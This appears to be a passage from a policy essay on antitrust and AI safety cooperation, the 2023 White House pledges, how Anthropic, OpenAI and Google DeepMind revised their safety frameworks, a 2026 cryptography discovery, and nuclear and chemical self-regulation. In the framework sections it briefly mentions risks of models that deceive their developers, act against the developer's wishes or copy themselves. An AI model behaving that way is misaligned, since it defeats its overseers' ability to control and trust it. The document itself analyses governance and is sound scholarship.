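Courts have sometimes allowed restrictions that a product can't exist without. In 1984 the US Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football because teams need common rules to play at all, but it still struck down the television plan at issue. The comparison helps AI developers only a little, since each can sell a model without its competitors' agreement. The industry-wide slowdown that Dario Amodei has called for would face the same difficulty unless a government ordered it.

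OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind: if a safety-conscious project comes close to building highly autonomous AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but assisting a competitor presumably requires the competitor's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

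If Halden and Tarn agree never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that a price war can't reduce their testing budgets, the agreement is illegal *per se*, which means a court won't consider the testing rationale as a defense. Each company can set a high price independently, or they can ask a legislature to make every developer pay for tests.

### Clearer guidance and the fear of a cartel

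Felstead accepts that existing law would probably allow most safety cooperation, but he is concerned that companies avoid it because they can't be sure it is legal. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

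He wants the agencies to write new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, a description of conduct they promise not to challenge. Since guidelines don't stop private lawsuits, he also suggests that Congress protect the exchange of information about frontier models' risks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this. For pauses, he proposes a narrow exception that would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. In the meantime, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

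The obvious objection is that this would protect a cartel. Developers could call an ordinary agreement not to compete a safety measure, delay expensive new models together and keep selling the old ones without fear of being overtaken. The withdrawn guidelines also had safe zones, but mostly for collaborators with no more than 20 percent of a market, or for research in which at least three independent competitors remained. Felstead concedes that these safe zones would probably not help frontier developers. A critic could reply that the limits were meant to exclude groups as powerful as an alliance of those developers.

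The objection is much stronger against pauses than against warnings about flaws, because companies can exploit a shared release calendar far more than a shared vulnerability. It also counts against making protection depend on purpose, as the draft bill does, because any company can say it acted for safety. The bill would let the agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct, but they would first have to find out about it. Requiring companies to file each agreement with an agency before it takes effect would make the safe harbour much harder to abuse.

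It is also unclear how much safety work antitrust law has prevented. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement after the guidelines were withdrawn, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models without any new exemption. The law may do more to discourage pauses in development, but developers also have commercial reasons to avoid those.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

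In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects online data. These weaknesses could endanger almost everyone who uses the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about unexpectedly fast progress. Private talks with the Trump administration had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

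Accounts of what the government asked for conflict. VandeHei reported that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported a similar request on 3 December. The NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the NSA has pushed back, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had reportedly already told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

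The public learned of the discoveries in stages. On 2 December the NSA, backed by eight technology companies, called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against those methods, and many people confused the two. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

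Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, the public faced no immediate threat and the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, though they originally expected the move to take several years.

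Outsiders have some independent confirmation of the discovery. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their AI found the flaws behind NSA warning* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal.

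The companies seem to have behaved responsibly, but they had little reason to do otherwise. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and publishing an attack would have angered governments and banks. They may have lost some scientific credit by keeping quiet, but they did not have to give up a product. The episode is therefore better evidence that rivals can handle a shared danger than that they would give up revenue to avoid one.

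Anthropic and OpenAI's cooperation with the government raises few antitrust problems. Telling the government about a flaw restricts no one's output, and two companies that separately accept an official request have not made an agreement with each other. The legal position of the new safeguards is a little less clear. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to stop their models from helping with certain research, a customer who needed that help could complain that they had jointly withheld a service. The companies would have a strong defence under the rule of reason, though an informal request from the NSA would not protect them as a law would.

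### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued the day before the joint statement that governments should not respond by slowing research. But in Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes caution about disclosing discoveries and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, because defenders may need time to replace a broken system.

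Goldwasser argues against slowing down research for two reasons. First, people trust a cipher because experts have spent years trying to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. Second, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stop, their adversaries may find the same weakness while American systems remain exposed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but whether her argument is sound doesn't depend on that interest.

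The case for a pause depends on how soon others could make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. But both used unreleased models that few others can match, though VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. If an attack needs a model that only American companies have, a pause could give banks and hospitals another year to change their systems, if they used the time, but if foreign developers are close behind, it would mostly delay the warning.

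Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser approvingly in their joint statement, but the safeguards they announced may also block the academics whose open scrutiny she values. Cryptographers testing a cipher ask a model for much the same help as criminals attacking it, and the companies have not explained how they will distinguish between them.

### Who could have overruled Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither company could overrule the other. If OpenAI had decided to publish its methods, Anthropic could have objected, but no contract or common body, including the Frontier Model Forum, had the legal power to stop OpenAI. Cloud partners might have had more leverage, because both companies need enormous amounts of computing power and some partners are entitled to advance notice of important decisions. But the FTC found nothing in the three partnerships it studied that clearly gave an investor a veto over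 research.

The government had more power, but no published procedure for this situation. The NSA reportedly made a request, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the voluntary White House accord when he reminded the companies to act responsibly. Officials could have tried something stronger, such as an export control letter like the one that made Anthropic switch off two models in June, but the companies could have challenged it in court.

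Officials may already have overruled developers on other occasions. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it as proactive. The NSA has the expertise to find dangers that most agencies would miss, and it can hardly publish the details of an unfixed flaw. But it also breaks codes, so it may want to leave unfixed a weakness that everyone else needs repaired. In this case it told people to make the repair. A court or a congressional committee with security clearance could check that it does so next time, and could hear complaints from companies that think the agency has blocked a model without good reason. A bank that has to replace its encryption can't see the findings or ask anyone to review the decision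 to keep them secret.

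## The 2023 White House pledges and company safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI made their encryption promises in December 2026, too recently for anyone to know how well they will keep them. Older promises have a longer record. Seven companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had signed by July 2024. The leading developers have also written safety frameworks and revised them several times, so it is possible to compare what they first promised with what they kept.

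### The eight commitments of 2023

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts attack models before release (known as red-teaming), looking for risks such as help with biological weapons
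2. share information about dangers with governments and one another
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against theft, including by insiders
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made an image or recording
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses
7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
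8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only generative models more powerful than any then available, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the available models. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. The change mattered most for companies behind the leaders. If Halden's best model had been far weaker than GPT-4, the July wording would have let Halden release a much stronger one untested, as long as it was still weaker than GPT-4. The September wording covered that release. Neither version covered a new model that was no more powerful than its maker's last one, however many people used it.

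The commitments were a stopgap that the companies intended to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. Fortune (2023) described them as a way to act immediately while the administration pressed Congress for legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed them in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations".

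The clause has no deadline and doesn't specify which regulations count. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover some of the same issues. A company could argue that these laws have replaced its pledges, or that only a federal law would. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

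The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, giving one point if they found enough evidence in public documents that the company had done what the indicator required, and zero if they didn't. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count.

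Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, nobody had defined how much a company must do to "protect children".

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members are also the companies with the most advanced models and the most to publish about them, so the gap doesn't show that membership improves conduct.

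| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other proof of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The score for watermarks is high partly because the scoring method gave full marks to companies that didn't make image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Half of the companies were in this group. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

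Wang and colleagues report two average scores for securing model weights, 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their detailed results. The averages differ because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in the other. By either average, companies scored lowest on this commitment, and at least ten scored zero.

### Scoring OpenAI on the security of its weights

The third commitment has three indicators, and OpenAI earned points on two of them, for a score of 67 percent. It got one point for describing how it protects its model weights, because it had published an account of a secure research environment, and another for limiting access to staff who need it, because it had described its access controls. It got no point for a programme to detect insider threats, because the researchers found no public evidence of one.

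Those two points count toward OpenAI's overall score of 25 out of 30. Anthropic also scored 67 percent on this commitment, but for different reasons. It had published evidence of an insider-threat programme but not enough about limits on access.

OpenAI lost the point, but it may have had a very good defence against insiders and kept it quiet because a detailed description would help a thief. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly.

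A high score can be just as misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Their method also would not detect whether a company had published an excellent policy and then ignored it.

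The scores are therefore good evidence of what companies chose to document, but much weaker evidence of how safely they behaved. They also can't show what the pledges changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but most would have done so anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments define what counts as success, fit each company's business, and require a public report on what the company did.

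### How the safety frameworks work

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from more countries this time and included G42, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they set.

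Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the model's weights.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

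### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow because the company keeps a public record of its changes. The table lists the main changes from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three; a model's ability to survive and copy itself leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing, and the self-copying threshold was too low |
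| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons | No more promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Misuse by many users was a likelier danger than theft by a few employees |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review | No more promise to meet the highest safety standards whatever competitors do | One company cannot make the whole industry safe |
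| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | None | None in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted part of a risk report | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer employees see the full risk report | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was very sensitive |

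Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's first policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

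Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite. It said the policy had partly succeeded, since the rules had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests and other developers had copied the idea. But it had expected tests to show clearly when a model had a dangerous capability, and they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial with human participants took so long that stronger models were available by the end.

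Slow federal action had also disappointed Anthropic, which had hoped that governments would step in by the time models needed defences against the best-equipped foreign spies. A RAND report had concluded that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

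### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon afterwards, praised the new version for clearer reasoning and for covering the risk that a model used internally might act against OpenAI's wishes. But it also noted that the safeguards sections generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

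The new version also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could talk people into almost anything. OpenAI said such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for its own models.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, adding recommended security levels for model weights and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, explaining that it was drawing on lessons from earlier versions. The two companies had similar models and much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether to track this risk.

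In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the background to its new safeguards was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company had also paused some of its frontier training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

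On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the framework required stronger safeguards as a result. The if-then rule seems to have worked roughly as intended in this case, since OpenAI measured a dangerous capability, announced it, and accepted the extra cost of the safeguards.

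There is some doubt about who inside OpenAI will apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because a team can lose its authority without losing its name.

### Clauses about competitors

All three developers have left themselves room to respond to careless competitors. OpenAI is the most explicit. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards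 more protective than the competitor's.

Anthropic's policy had a similar exception before the 2026 rewrite. It said that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic would add little to the existing danger. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 leaves out this exception when it describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Even with the exception, the earlier promise was firmer than the current one.

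Three commitments in the current policy depend on competitors. In these commitments, "highly capable" describes a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly leads the field, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
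- If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own models until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay anything.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to. The public has the most reason to worry about this case, because it is when a company has the most to lose by holding back.

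Google's February 2025 framework took a similar position in more general terms. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

Suppose Halden and Tarn both have a clause like OpenAI's. Tarn releases a risky model with weak filters, Halden relaxes its own filters a little in response, and Tarn cites Halden's decision when it relaxes again. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's second commitment could work in the opposite direction, because Anthropic rewards careful competitors by promising to be as careful as they are. The commitment requires strong evidence about all of them at once, so a single secretive developer could keep it from ever applying.

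### Learning or retreat

Supporters see the revisions as the expected result of writing rules for a technology that barely exists and then having to use them. An Anthropic employee who helped devise these policies in 2023 defends the change this way in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reviewing which of the original goals worked out and which didn't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously agrees, preferring honesty about a company's limits to promises it won't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

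The less charitable reading is that companies make strict promises about distant dangers and loosen them as the dangers approach. We would expect many revisions under either reading, so counting them doesn't show which is right, but their timing and direction are more useful evidence.

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect. It narrowed its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, one week before the date on which it would assess its models for its next risk report. This timing looks bad, but it is suggestive at most, because people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it.

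Anthropic's review of its first year is more revealing. Its policy page lists four ways in which the company fell short of the original text (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed most of these lapses. The company then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay could have justified an extra week, but it doesn't by itself explain an extra three months. The longer interval may still have been right, because Anthropic found that rushed tests were worse.

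There is less room to dispute that competition influenced the largest revision, because Anthropic itself gave it as a reason. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, but that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its firmest promise before the promise had become impossible to keep, so no one can know whether it would have kept it.

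The revisions also made some things stricter. Anthropic now publishes far more about its risks than it did in 2023, and it has sometimes met its commitments early. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own filters, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, though Anthropic graded the result itself.

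What the companies do next would be better evidence. If Anthropic's reason for the rewrite is sincere, it should restore the stricter promises once competitors adopt similar ones or the law requires them. A developer that is learning should also sometimes tighten a rule even when that delays a profitable release. If companies keep raising the thresholds just before their models reach them, retreat is the better explanation for the changes.

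### Whether the companies follow their frameworks

The best independent evidence so far is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

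METR examined the section on the threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly a main cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, AI improves ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. The rate has then doubled if AI improves 81-fold in a single year.

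METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models on 15 July was low. Anthropic had judged that the models had not crossed the threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would be about a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

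This was a serious check, because outsiders saw the evidence, disagreed with the company on an important point and published the disagreement. It was also narrow, since METR reviewed one section of one company's report and could not make Anthropic change its conclusion. The review doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google follow their own frameworks. Anthropic also promises in its policy that a third party will review about once a year whether it has followed its procedures, but that review does not cover whether its conclusions about risk are right.

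The policy is also partly circular, because outside review becomes compulsory when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and has to black out important parts of its report. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it has no automatic duty to let anyone outside the company correct the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power in version 3.2 matters because it lets the Trust ask for a review anyway.

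Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its share listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expected from them, so investors and the public can't test the forecast.

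Under the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, and risk reports with outside review. Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop the company from training a stronger model. Anthropic promises to delay only if it clearly leads or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, and either condition would have been hard to establish in November 2026.

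On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several voluntary restrictions in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), while continuing to reject a general pause in AI development. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026). It would use the time to improve protection of the model's weights and bring the model's behaviour closer to its developers' intentions. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would also not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

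Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race this close, and not what one would expect if Anthropic were retreating from its safety commitments. Investors did not punish the company for it, and its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, partly because technology stocks were recovering and partly because the company was joining major share indexes. The harder decision comes in January, when Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safeguards have improved enough to start training.

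## Nuclear power, aviation and chemicals as self-policing industries

Some older industries have policed themselves for decades, long enough to show whether companies keep expensive promises. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another since the early 1980s, apparently with good results. Chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct in the late 1980s, but it has achieved much less.

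### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict rules from the regulator, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

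INPO has no legal authority over its members. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, fines their operators and can order plants to shut down. INPO's standards cover more than the NRC's rules and are meant to exceed the legal minimum.

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and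 reviewing their report. On site, they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and management. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) quotes one executive as saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

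INPO's grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers their losses from plant damage, decontamination and power interruptions, and charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and could lose its cover. No utility had left INPO when the oil spill commission reported.

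INPO's most famous case shows how these pressures work together. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. A panel of industry experts assembled by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO helped to remove the managers, but more than two years of peer pressure had not fixed the plant before the NRC closed it.

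### Whether INPO made nuclear power safer

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of INPO. The title refers to the utilities' shared position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Rees writes that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". He calls the new arrangement communitarian regulation and considers it a surprising success.

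In the three decades after INPO's founding, automatic emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants became much less common, and one measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. The oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit. It also reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said INPO had inspected some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

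Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused, because there is no comparable group of American utilities outside it. Public regulation also changed in the same period. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) presents evidence that plants became safer when the industry lost the favourable regulatory and political treatment it had enjoyed since 1954. Both explanations could be right, since utilities probably took INPO's warnings more seriously once the government was less friendly to them.

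Confidentiality has helped INPO but has also left the public less informed. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was then substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them.

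The GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned a relief valve that could disable a safety system if set incorrectly. The utilities knew about the general problem, but people living near their plants might not have. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. INPO officials argued that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. That is a good reason to keep interviews with plant workers private, but a much weaker reason to withhold notices about equipment problems.

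The arrangement is still in place. INPO wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, an account of American nuclear safety published in May 2026.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also lost public trust. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant told chemical companies apart. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that such codes have appeared only in industries the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

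In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada, compulsory for its members. The programme contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. A code might require a company to keep reducing waste, for example, but let the company choose the target. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel those that fell short, but by the end of the 1990s it had never done so.

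A shared reputation lets companies free-ride on others' improvements. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists two related dangers. Polluters may be especially keen to join a self-regulation program because membership makes them look respectable (adverse selection). Companies may also make less effort after joining because nobody can see what they are doing (moral hazard).

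*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether Responsible Care had these problems by studying 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must report emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry, and combined the results for each company.

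Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a second one that controlled for fixed differences between companies, which relied only on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that membership made companies worse. They were more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than non-members.

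The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so a Responsible Care member could truthfully advertise large improvements. But after 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

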